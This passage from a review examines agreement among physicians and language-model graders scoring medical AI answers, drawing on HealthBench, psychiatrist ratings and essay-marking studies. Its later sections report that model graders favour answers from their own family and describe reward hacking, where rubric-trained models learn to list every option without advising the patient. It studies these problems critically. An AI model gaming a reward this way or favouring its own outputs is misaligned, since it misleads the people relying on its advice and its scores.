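Few of the doctors, therefore, were consistently harsh or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Examiner stringency accounted for a much larger share in PLAB 2, about 16% at a single station, but those examiners chose a number out of 12. A doctor's general severity probably has less effect on the answer to a yes-or-no question about a stated criterion.

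The criterion matters more, but mainly because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Medical specialty also explained little of it, and a program that compared the full text of disputed and undisputed items did no better than chance at telling them apart.

### What the residual contains

The 81.8% describes variation in the labels rather than variation between doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as disagreement specific to each item and equate it with pattern noise and occasion noise, but it also includes differences between answers. If two doctors both mark one answer "met" and another "not met" on the same criterion, they agree perfectly, yet the difference between the two answers goes into the residual because the statistical model has no term for the answer.

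We can roughly estimate how much of the residual comes from disagreement between doctors. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance between doctors who label the same item is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree, which gives 0.11. Subtracting the part due to differences in general leniency (0.004) leaves 0.106 for their other disagreements. The residual is 0.148, so the remaining 0.042 must come from differences between answers that the doctors agree on.

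| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's general leniency | 0.004 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.029 | 15.8% |
| Differences between answers that doctors agree on | 0.042 | 23.3% |
| One doctor's reaction to one item, and chance | 0.106 | 58.5% |

By this estimate, more than a quarter of the residual is not disagreement. The rest mixes a doctor's settled view of a particular answer with chance, and the data cannot separate the two because no doctor labelled the same item twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that chance might make up 20% to 40% of the residual, by analogy with the pathologists who repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time, but they acknowledge that they have no data on this.

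The table also shows that doctors graded about as consistently on HealthBench as on another benchmark, MedHELM. Clinicians who scored MedHELM answers on a scale had an ICC of 0.43. The comparable figure for HealthBench is about 0.39, which counts both the variance due to the criterion and the differences between answers that doctors agreed on. Borgohain and Mariathas compare the 0.43 with their own 2.4%, but the 2.4% is the doctors' share of the variance, which an ICC treats as error.

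Their conclusion that individual leniency matters little still holds, since leniency makes up only about 4% of the variance between doctors who label the same item. Their view that most of the limit on agreement is "structural" has weaker support. They base it on the finding that each of their best predictors explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But 94.1% of items had exactly two raters, so for each of these items we know only whether one pair happened to disagree. Suppose pairs of doctors had a 10% chance of disagreeing on half of the items and a 35% chance on the other half. Knowing which half each item belonged to would still explain only 9% of the variance in disagreement. A predictor can therefore explain a small percentage of the variance and still identify a large and useful difference between items.

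### Is this case specificity?

Borgohain and Mariathas also link their residual to case specificity. They note that 81.8% is close to the roughly 80% of error that Norman and colleagues traced to individual questions in Canadian examinations.

The match is probably a coincidence. The Canadian figure is a share of the error alone, while the 81.8% is a share of all the variance, including real differences between answers. The Canadian examinations also assessed students, whereas the doctors in HealthBench assessed answers. Most of the residual in HealthBench arises because two doctors label the same answer differently.

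Testing for case specificity in medical AI would require treating each model as a candidate and checking whether the best model in one conversation is also the best in the next. The HealthBench analysis can't be used for this because it does not include which model wrote each answer. It does suggest that a doctor who is lenient about one item is not reliably lenient about another, which is closer to pattern noise among examiners than to case specificity among candidates.

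### Middling answers and missing context

Doctors disagreed most about middling answers. They disagreed on 1.9% of items when an answer's pass rate was above 94%, compared with 38.5% when it was below 50%. In the fitted curve, disagreement falls again for the very worst answers. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because unanimous labels push the pass rate towards 0 or 100% and split ones pull it towards the middle. When Borgohain and Mariathas estimated an answer's quality without the item in question, a weaker version of the pattern remained.

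*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has similar evidence from two separate groups of physicians, who each made 82,500 met-or-not decisions about the same answers. It measures agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and equals 1 when the groups agree perfectly. The results ranged from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2. The answers that divided the groups were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug. One doctor will give credit for what an answer implies, and another will want it in writing. (One group consisted mostly of residents and the other mostly of more senior doctors, so experience may explain some of the difference.)

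To look for deeper causes, Borgohain and Mariathas used tags that physicians had attached to some of the HealthBench conversations in a separate exercise. Some tags marked conversations in which the user had left out important information or written something ambiguous. Others marked conversations in which the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself.

| Type of conversation | Items on which doctors disagreed | Odds ratio |
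|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 (the baseline) |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The probability of disagreement is 28% for conversations with missing information and about 13% for those with no uncertainty. The probability roughly doubles, but the odds (28 to 72 compared with about 13 to 87) are 2.55 times as high, and this is the odds ratio. Medical uncertainty could modestly lower the odds of disagreement, modestly raise them, or have no effect (the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio is 0.82 to 1.25).

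Doctors may disagree more when information is missing because they fill the gap with different assumptions. But the comparison does not hold the grading criteria constant. Conversations with missing information probably have more criteria about whether the model should have asked for more, and doctors disagreed on 30.0% of items about seeking context, the highest rate of any group. The difference in criteria may therefore explain some of the extra disagreement.

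The result for medical uncertainty is more surprising, but it does not show that doctors agree when the medicine is uncertain. In the example of the 78-year-old woman with the tiny lung clot, the invented panel split 6–3–1 over treatment. All ten doctors could still agree on whether an answer met the criterion "recommends an anticoagulant", because they would only have to read the answer. The four who would not prescribe the drug would object to the criterion, but they couldn't express that with a met-or-not label. Such labels move legitimate disagreement from the grading to the writing of the rubric, where the HealthBench analysis can't detect it.

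Some criteria require an opinion, for instance on whether a response is "appropriate". Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement when a criterion used more evaluative language, but this language explained only about 1% of the variation.

### Three psychiatrists

Doctors who score answers on broad scales have more room to apply their own standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three psychiatrists score 360 answers to invented messages about mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

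Raters agreed poorly on all eight criteria. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the model states its limits and refers people to professionals) to 0.295 for active listening.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other subjects. The average deviation among their scores was 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most disputed categories, although their table shows a slightly higher deviation, 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point. The extreme cases are more worrying, because seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

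In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally accepted it if not. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and never seek help. Psychiatrist C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another, and that a model has very little information about who is reading.

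These priorities help explain the scores for boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C gave high marks only when the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A gave high marks if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied coherent but incompatible standards, which more training could not reconcile.

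That is plausible, but the rubric contributed too. It defines a 4 as an answer that clearly states the model's role and recommends professional care when needed, and a 2 as one that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a psychiatrist without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits half of each description. Splitting the scale into two yes-or-no criteria would probably have removed much of the disagreement about the scores, though A and C would still have differed over how much it matters that an answer doesn't mention it comes from an AI.

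The harm scores fit the explanation less well. In the printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, and C gave the highest scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood). If C followed the rubric, C thought the answers were less dangerous than A or B did, and so was not a consistently demanding psychiatrist. Jafari and colleagues interpret the high scores the opposite way and say that C saw the most potential for harm.

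With only three raters, the study also can't separate the effect of clinical philosophy from other differences between individuals. Rater A may score generously because they put safety first, or may just be generous. Distinguishing these explanations would require several psychiatrists with each philosophy. The confidence interval for the pooled ICC is narrow (0.245 to 0.293), but scoring more answers can't show how three other psychiatrists would have differed. All three raters trained in the United States, and none scored an answer twice. They explained their standards only after they had finished scoring, so they may have been rationalizing habits they hadn't thought about before. The study is good evidence that qualified experts can differ this much with the same rubric, but it doesn't show how common that is.

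### Why an ICC of 0.94 is not three times better than 0.30

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, seem to have found the opposite. Five senior specialists scored reports that 16 language models and 60 practising doctors wrote on 60 real outpatients. The ICCs ranged from 0.748 for instructions on how to take the medicine to 0.940 for the Western diagnosis.

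However, these ICCs describe the average of five raters' scores, while the psychiatrists' 0.087 to 0.295 describes one rater's. As with examiners, an average is more reliable than a single score. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k raters is:

k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The table uses this formula to put both studies on the same footing.

| Scores | One rater | Average of three | Average of five |
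|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists, lowest (boundaries) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Psychiatrists, highest (active listening) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Chinese medicine, lowest (how to take the medicine) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Chinese medicine, highest (Western diagnosis) | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The specialists in Chinese medicine still agreed better, but their lowest result is now quite close to the psychiatrists' highest.

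An ICC also rises when the graded answers vary more in quality, even if the raters are no more careful. Xie and colleagues included some very weak models. One gave the same traditional diagnosis to 42 of the 60 patients, and another prescribed the same decoction for 32. Any specialist would mark these answers down, which makes agreement look better. For the scores on how to take the medicine, the five-rater ICC was 0.645 for the models' reports and 0.643 for the doctors', but 0.748 when the same scores were pooled.

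When we consider only reports by doctors, the five-rater ICC for prescriptions falls to 0.668, or about 0.29 for one rater. That is almost the same as the psychiatrists' result for active listening. The psychiatrists graded four capable models, so they had no obviously hopeless answers to agree on.

Percentages of agreement are also hard to compare. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' scores from several studies. Physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time on one set of management cases but 67% on a set of diagnostic cases. The diagnostic rubric had 19 points, which gives two doctors many more ways to differ. Buckley and colleagues warn that other graders may not reproduce a small panel's results, even with the same published rubric.

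### Noise, poorly specified cases or different standards?

Researchers who average doctors' grades treat disagreement as noise. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) provide some support for this in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*. They had three medical students, not doctors, grade each of 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems to patients' questions about their hospital stays. The students agreed poorly, with kappas from 0.159 to 0.347. But when the researchers ranked the systems by how well they answered the question, one grade per answer gave nearly the same ranking as all three (rank correlation 0.96, where 1 means an identical order).

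Each system had 100 answers, so one student's odd grades had little effect on its rank. The two rankings also shared some grades, which makes them look more alike. Still, this is reasonable evidence that averaging works for comparing systems. Averaging is less helpful for judging whether one particular answer is safe.

Averaging also works badly when raters consistently differ in the same direction. If A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3. In the psychiatrists' rubric, a 3 describes an answer with a partial disclaimer, though perhaps neither A nor C saw one. Recruiting more psychiatrists would make the average steadier, but the score would still depend on how many of them shared C's view.

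If doctors disagree because cases and rubrics are poorly specified, clearer ones should help them agree. The HealthBench result on missing information supports this, and so does the history of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, report an early trial in which clinicians rated the same conversation differently 57% of the time, which the researchers attributed to limited training and unclear wording. The developers then revised the rubric, trained the raters and gave them a form with 30 specific items. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found that six clinicians who used the form on 90 conversations disagreed only 25% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was 0.77.

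The conversations and rating categories changed between the two trials, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the rubric and training. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback on their agreement during the study. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Even so, the study is strong evidence that clinicians can grade answers about suicide consistently.

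The raters' agreement is weaker evidence that they share the same standards. VERA-MH's rubric classes a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Psychiatrist C would probably think this rule too lenient, but could apply it as consistently as Psychiatrist A. The people who wrote the rubric had already decided the question that divided the psychiatrists, and the raters' agreement can't show whether that decision was a good one.

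## Can a language model take the examiner's place?

Doctors wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but a language model does nearly all the grading. Doctors don't have time to grade every answer in a large test, let alone every answer a model writes during training. Model graders often agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. This is the usual defence for using them, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

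### From an answer to a score

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and reproduced the grading instructions. The model grader receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion with its points, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. The answer must satisfy every part of a criterion to be marked true, but it need not include every example listed after "such as". Negative criteria work the same way, so a concise answer should be marked false for "is overly verbose". The grader repeats this for each criterion, and an ordinary program adds up the points.

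Suppose a rubric for the 78-year-old woman with the tiny lung clot gives 8 points for explaining both options, an anticoagulant and monitoring, 6 for asking whether she is more afraid of a clot or a bleed, and 6 for saying when to seek urgent help. It deducts 10 for recommending a clot-dissolving drug. An answer that explains both options and says when to seek urgent help scores 14/20, or 0.7. If the grader wrongly decides that the answer recommends a clot-dissolving drug, the score falls to 0.2.

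Model graders are popular because they are cheap. Hisada and colleagues needed 110,808 verdicts to compare 18 models. A doctor spending one minute on each would need about 1,850 hours. The cheapest commercial grader they tested would have cost about $93 for all of them.

### As good as another doctor?

Borgohain and Mariathas give the best-known figures for HealthBench. Its grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 when compared with physicians. F1 combines how often a grader's "met" verdicts are right with the share of met criteria it finds, and macro-F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. GPT-4.1 did much better than chance, because with 77% of the labels "met", tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of roughly 0.46. Two physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the kind of criterion, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians over the same range.

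*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a jury of three models to score answers. The jury's ICC with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. But these figures come from only 56 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On one of the two sets of answers, the jury's ICC was lower than the clinicians' (0.31 against 0.46). BERTScore, a formula that measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, reached 0.44 overall, which is also above the 0.43 between clinicians. Bedi and colleagues first rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, so the ICC couldn't show whether the jury was much too strict.

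Many of these comparisons also use different standards for models and doctors. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians grade the same answers, then resolved their disagreements to produce reference labels. Nine model graders matched these labels with an F1 of 0.795 to 0.851, while the two physicians scored higher, at 0.858 and 0.898. This comparison favors the physicians, because their own labels went into the reference. But all nine models look better than a doctor if their scores are instead compared with how well the physicians matched each other, an F1 of 0.756.

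If two doctors each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A grader that is right 85% of the time then agrees with the correct answers more often than the doctors agree with each other, even though it makes 50% more mistakes than either doctor.

Whether graders match physicians also depends on the labels used for comparison. Hisada and colleagues could check graders against HealthBench's original English physician labels for 52 of the conversations. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728.

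Even so, matching physicians is a common pass mark. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports that a jury of ten models had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority vote of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The task was to decide whether particular facts appeared in a clinical summary, which leaves less room for opinion than most grading. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts a grader if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. A smaller validation study gives a wider interval, so under the second criterion a grader that is worse than the physicians is more likely to pass if the study is small.

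### When a coin matches an expert

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why parity with experts can mislead even when the comparison is fair. Suppose researchers treat the majority opinion as the right answer, and each expert sides with the majority with probability p. An expert's expected accuracy is then p. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip is right half the time whatever the experts think, so at p = 0.5 the expert and the coin have the same expected score.

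On a test of 100 questions, an expert with a probability p = 0.9 of answering each one correctly has a 99% chance of getting at least 80 right. Flipping a coin for each answer has almost no chance of reaching 80. If p = 0.6, the expert's chance falls to about 1 in 60,000. A low score for experts may therefore be due more to the questions than to the experts.

Most tests mix clear questions with disputed ones, so a good result on one kind can hide a bad result on the other. Suppose doctors split 60–40 on 80 answers and all agree on another 20. A typical doctor would match the majority on 68 of the 100 (48 + 20). A grader that does equally well on the disputed answers but gets a quarter of the clear ones wrong would match it on 63 (48 + 15), so its overall score would look nearly as good as a doctor's.

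Elangovan and colleagues looked for this pattern in 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the reference labels, and the researchers compared AI models with three other radiologists. The table gives F1 scores for Google's Gemini 3 on two findings, sorted by how many of the five agreed.

| Finding | Radiologists in the majority | X-rays | Gemini 3 | Other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
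| Enlarged heart | 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Enlarged heart | All X-rays | 500 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | All X-rays | 500 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

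For enlarged hearts, the overall gap is 0.02, but the gap on the clearest X-rays is 0.35. This is the most striking result, but it is fragile because only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and a few errors could account for most of the gap. Accuracy on all 162 was 91% for the model and 98% for the radiologists. The result for support devices is based on far more positive cases, but there the overall scores already showed that the model was worse.

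Disputed cases also make it harder to compare models. Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on the X-rays that split the radiologists 3–2, but Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones. Measures that correct for chance don't seem to avoid the problem. Elangovan and colleagues cite experiments in which such measures also made a poor performer look as good as an expert, though they haven't proved why this happens.

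They recommend collecting several expert opinions on each case, reporting results separately by level of agreement, and relying most on the cases where experts agree. HealthBench's physician labels can't fully support this, because nearly every item had only two raters. If doctors would split 60–40 on an item, two chosen at random would still agree 52% of the time, so their agreement doesn't show that the item is clear. Five doctors chosen at random would be unanimous on such an item only about 9% of the time.

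These results show that an average can hide a weakness, but they don't show that model graders have one, because the X-ray models were reading images, not grading text. High-agreement cases can show whether a grader detects the error when a doctor offers the 78-year-old woman a clot-dissolving drug, but not whether it fairly scores answers that recommend an anticoagulant or monitoring.

### Nine graders and ten German physicians

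*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* avoids the mismatched comparison. Five language models filled in the missing term in 3,800 German exam-style questions, for example the name of the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Ten physicians and nine model graders then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten physicians marked the answers to a core set of 200 questions.

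On this core set, the mean kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612. The researchers also compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine, and the average rose to 0.709 because a consensus is steadier than one colleague. Each grader's score is its kappa with the consensus of all ten physicians. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.616, which is about the same as the pairwise average but well below the consensus average, the fairer comparison. Gemini 3 Flash came much closer, with 0.694. The weakest grader, Gemma 3 4B, scored 0.327.

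Gemini 3 Flash is therefore almost as good as a typical physician at this task. But the task was easy to specify, because each answer was a word or short phrase and the graders could see a reference answer. Deciding whether a long reply to a worried patient "adequately conveys urgency" is much harder.

The study also looked for favouritism by comparing each grader's marks with those that graders from other model families gave the same answers. Of the five models that graded their own answers, four gave marks 8 to 16 percentage points higher than graders from other families did, and the fifth gave marks 4 points lower. Graders also gave higher marks to answers from a different model in their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points.

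These differences could come partly from general leniency, though not from the quality of the answers, since all the graders marked the same ones. A grader that is lenient with every model's answers will also be lenient with its own, and the calculation doesn't subtract this. A better test would compare a grader's leniency towards its own answers with its leniency towards other models' answers. Until then, it is sensible to use a grader from a different family, but the 8 to 16 points may overstate the favouritism.

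Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine graders abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. A grader that never abstains doesn't flag any verdicts for a doctor to check. But the study didn't test whether graders abstained on the answers they would have marked incorrectly. The two graders that abstained most were the least accurate, so a high abstention rate doesn't indicate good judgement.

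### Stringency, halo effects and new versions

A high kappa or correlation does not show how a grader behaves as an examiner. Human examiners can be consistently strict, let one impression influence every mark, or change their standards over time. Researchers have begun to look for the same faults in model graders.

The best medical evidence is about how strictly the models grade. All nine graders that Hisada and colleagues tested scored answers lower than the physicians' reference did, with an average shortfall ranging from 0.05 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.22 for GPT-6.1-Sol on a scale where 1 is full marks. When the researchers let Qwen reason before giving its verdict, its shortfall rose to between 0.08 and 0.11 and its agreement with the reference fell.

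The most thorough study of model graders as examiners used school essays, and no one has repeated it in medicine. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) covered 12 models, each of which marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam at least three times. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 below. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant difference, so someone choosing a grader by correlation alone would miss the 219-point gap between the most lenient model and the strictest.

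Differences in graders' average stringency accounted for 16.7% of the variance in single marks. On a set of English essays, two trained people differed much less than the models did. Their average marks differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale.

A grader's strictness doesn't change how it ranks answers, but it matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest graders failed 56% of all the essays even though the human marks would have passed them. Adjusting its marks using 100 essays already scored by people cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%. The adjustment corrected the grader's average mark but didn't make it much better at identifying which essays should pass.

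The evidence on halo effects is less clear, and Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models are more prone to them than people. A halo effect occurs when a general impression of an answer influences the marks for separate qualities, so that a fluent essay gets extra credit for its argument. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that models might be more prone to this than trained people, but the models and people marked different essays using different rubrics. When they scored the same qualities in the same essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human markers.

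Scoring each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect in the essay study. HealthBench also gives the grader one criterion at a time, which probably helps. But the grader still reads the whole answer each time, so a confident tone could influence every verdict.

A model grader's stringency can also change when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and stringency changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would think its students had become much worse at writing. One model also became unavailable during the study.

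A developer of medical AI could make the same mistake by comparing this year's model, scored by a new grader, with last year's, scored by the old one. A simple precaution is to keep a fixed set of answers and have each new version of the grader score them again. In the essay study, 20 essays would usually have been enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest, a change of 19 points, would have taken about 100.

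### Prompts, models and repeated runs

A grader may also change its verdict when it marks the same answer twice. Hisada and colleagues found that 7.3% of verdicts changed on re-grading against the same criterion. Their rubrics have about 13 criteria each, so on average about one verdict per answer would change.

An obvious remedy is to run the grader several times and average the results. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses generalizability theory to compare repeated runs with varying the instructions' wording or using several models. The data are simulated marks for short requests written by learners of English, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't describe any real grader.

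| Wordings | Models | Runs of each | Total runs per answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

With one model and one wording, repeated runs agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91 to 0.94). But the reliability of a single run was only 0.74 when Kishore included the variation from using another acceptable model or wording. Repeating the run five times barely helped because every repeat used the same model and wording, much as ten examiners watching one performance are less useful than ten separate cases. Four runs spread over two models and two wordings were much more reliable.

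The evidence for this advice from real medical data is mixed. In the German study, the best team of five graders agreed with the physicians at a kappa of 0.695, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers had picked the team using the same 200 questions. But in *MedFactEval*, the jury of ten did substantially better than any of its members. A larger panel should give steadier scores, but those scores will be closer to the doctors' only if the panel's members make different mistakes.

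Developers would like to check a grader without paying doctors for reference labels. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, suggest comparing a grader with people only if its scores stay stable when the instructions contain a typing error, an extra line break or a synonym. This test can reject a bad grader before anyone pays for human labels. They also treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model isn't capable of grading, which is harder to defend.

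Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such a figure depends partly on how much the answers differ in quality. Zhu wrote short science answers with a known correct verdict on every criterion and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it could not distinguish Claude from a grader that made no mistakes. In simulations that kept Claude's error rate of 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were.

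Comparing Claude's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. Claude gave credit for 10.4% of the points that answers had left out, but missed only 0.1% of those they contained. The medical graders in Japan erred in the opposite direction, so developers can't assume that model graders are generally lenient or strict. Developers need to measure both kinds of error against labels they trust, preferably for each criterion, since five of the 130 criteria in Zhu's test accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

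### Perfectly repeatable and still wrong

Averaging repeated runs reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a grader scores an answer 0.22 too low on average, as GPT-6.1-Sol did in the Japanese comparison, and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.10. The typical error is 0.24 with one run and 0.22 when 25 runs are averaged, and more runs would not bring it below 0.22.

Using several models doesn't help if they share the bias. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all three simulated models but not into the human markers. The models' combined score still correlated at 0.88 with the human average and passed the usual tests of agreement. The bias even made the scores look more reliable, because every model gave long texts higher marks. Kishore could detect it only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length.

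A grader can also apply a criterion correctly when the criterion is wrong. Hisada and colleagues found several wrong criteria in HealthBench. One rubric deducted 8 points for telling someone who was with a patient in severe chest pain what to do as the ambulance arrives, which is good advice. Another, for a breastfeeding woman on an antidepressant, gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose but deducted 10 for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first.

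A criterion can also be right in one country and wrong in another. In one conversation from Brazil, someone has acute chest pain, and the rubric gives 9 points for advising a call to the Brazilian emergency services. After a plain translation into Japanese, none of the 54 answers from 18 models earned those points. 48 of the same answers earned them when the researchers changed the criterion to Japan's emergency number, 119. The grader had correctly judged that none of the answers gave a Brazilian number.

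The usual validation study would not necessarily reveal a bad criterion of either kind, because the physicians in it, like the grader, judge whether the answer meets the criterion.

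## What happens when a model is trained against the mark scheme?

A bad criterion or a lenient grader distorts a test result. If developers also train on the scores, the same fault changes the model.

### From verdicts to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for turning a grader's verdicts into a reward:

reward = [sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] ÷ sum of |w| over all criteria

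Here w is a criterion's weight, |w| is the weight without its sign, and g is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. An answer gains by meeting positive criteria and by avoiding negative ones, and the reward always falls between 0 and 1. (HealthBench divides by the positive points alone, so an answer gains nothing there by avoiding a harmful act, but loses points for committing one.)

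Suppose a rubric for the 78-year-old woman with the tiny lung clot gives 5 points for asking about bleeding, 4 for naming anticoagulation, 3 for naming monitoring and −6 for recommending a clot-dissolving drug. The absolute values of these weights add up to 18.

| Answer | Bleeding | Anticoagulation | Monitoring | Avoids clot-dissolving drug | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about bleeding and lists every option without choosing | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 18/18 |
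| Asks about bleeding and commits to an anticoagulant | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 15/18 |
| Asks about bleeding and commits to monitoring | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 14/18 |
| Asks about bleeding and recommends an anticoagulant plus a clot-dissolving drug | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9/18 |
| Only tells her to see a doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6/18 |

Every criterion is reasonable, yet the top score goes to an answer that never tells the woman what to do.

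Mahmoud and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Their model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only the first four answers in the table, the average is 14/18. The list scores 1.23 standard deviations above the average, the anticoagulant answer 0.31 above, the monitoring answer exactly on it, and the dangerous answer 1.54 below. So the model becomes less likely to recommend the clot-dissolving drug, as the rubric's writers wanted.

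Later in training, the model no longer gives the dangerous answer, and a typical group might contain the two committed answers and two lists. The average is now 16.25/18, and both committed answers fall below it, so the procedure discourages them, including the one it had encouraged earlier. Once all the answers are lists, their rewards are equal and this prompt provides no further training signal.

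### Higher scores on HealthBench

Rubric training raises scores on medical benchmarks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used rubrics written for individual questions as a reward, but its medical data consisted mainly of exam-style questions, according to *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2026). *ClinAlign* instead started from 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to fit the majority's choice. Other physicians then corrected the rubrics, which took 632 hours in total and cost about $15,000.

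They also distilled the rubrics into 119 principles that GPT-5.1 could use to write rubrics for new questions. The table shows how each kind of rubric changed the scores of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard (difficult conversations) | HealthBench | Medical reasoning (LLMEval-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 |
| Draft rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 |
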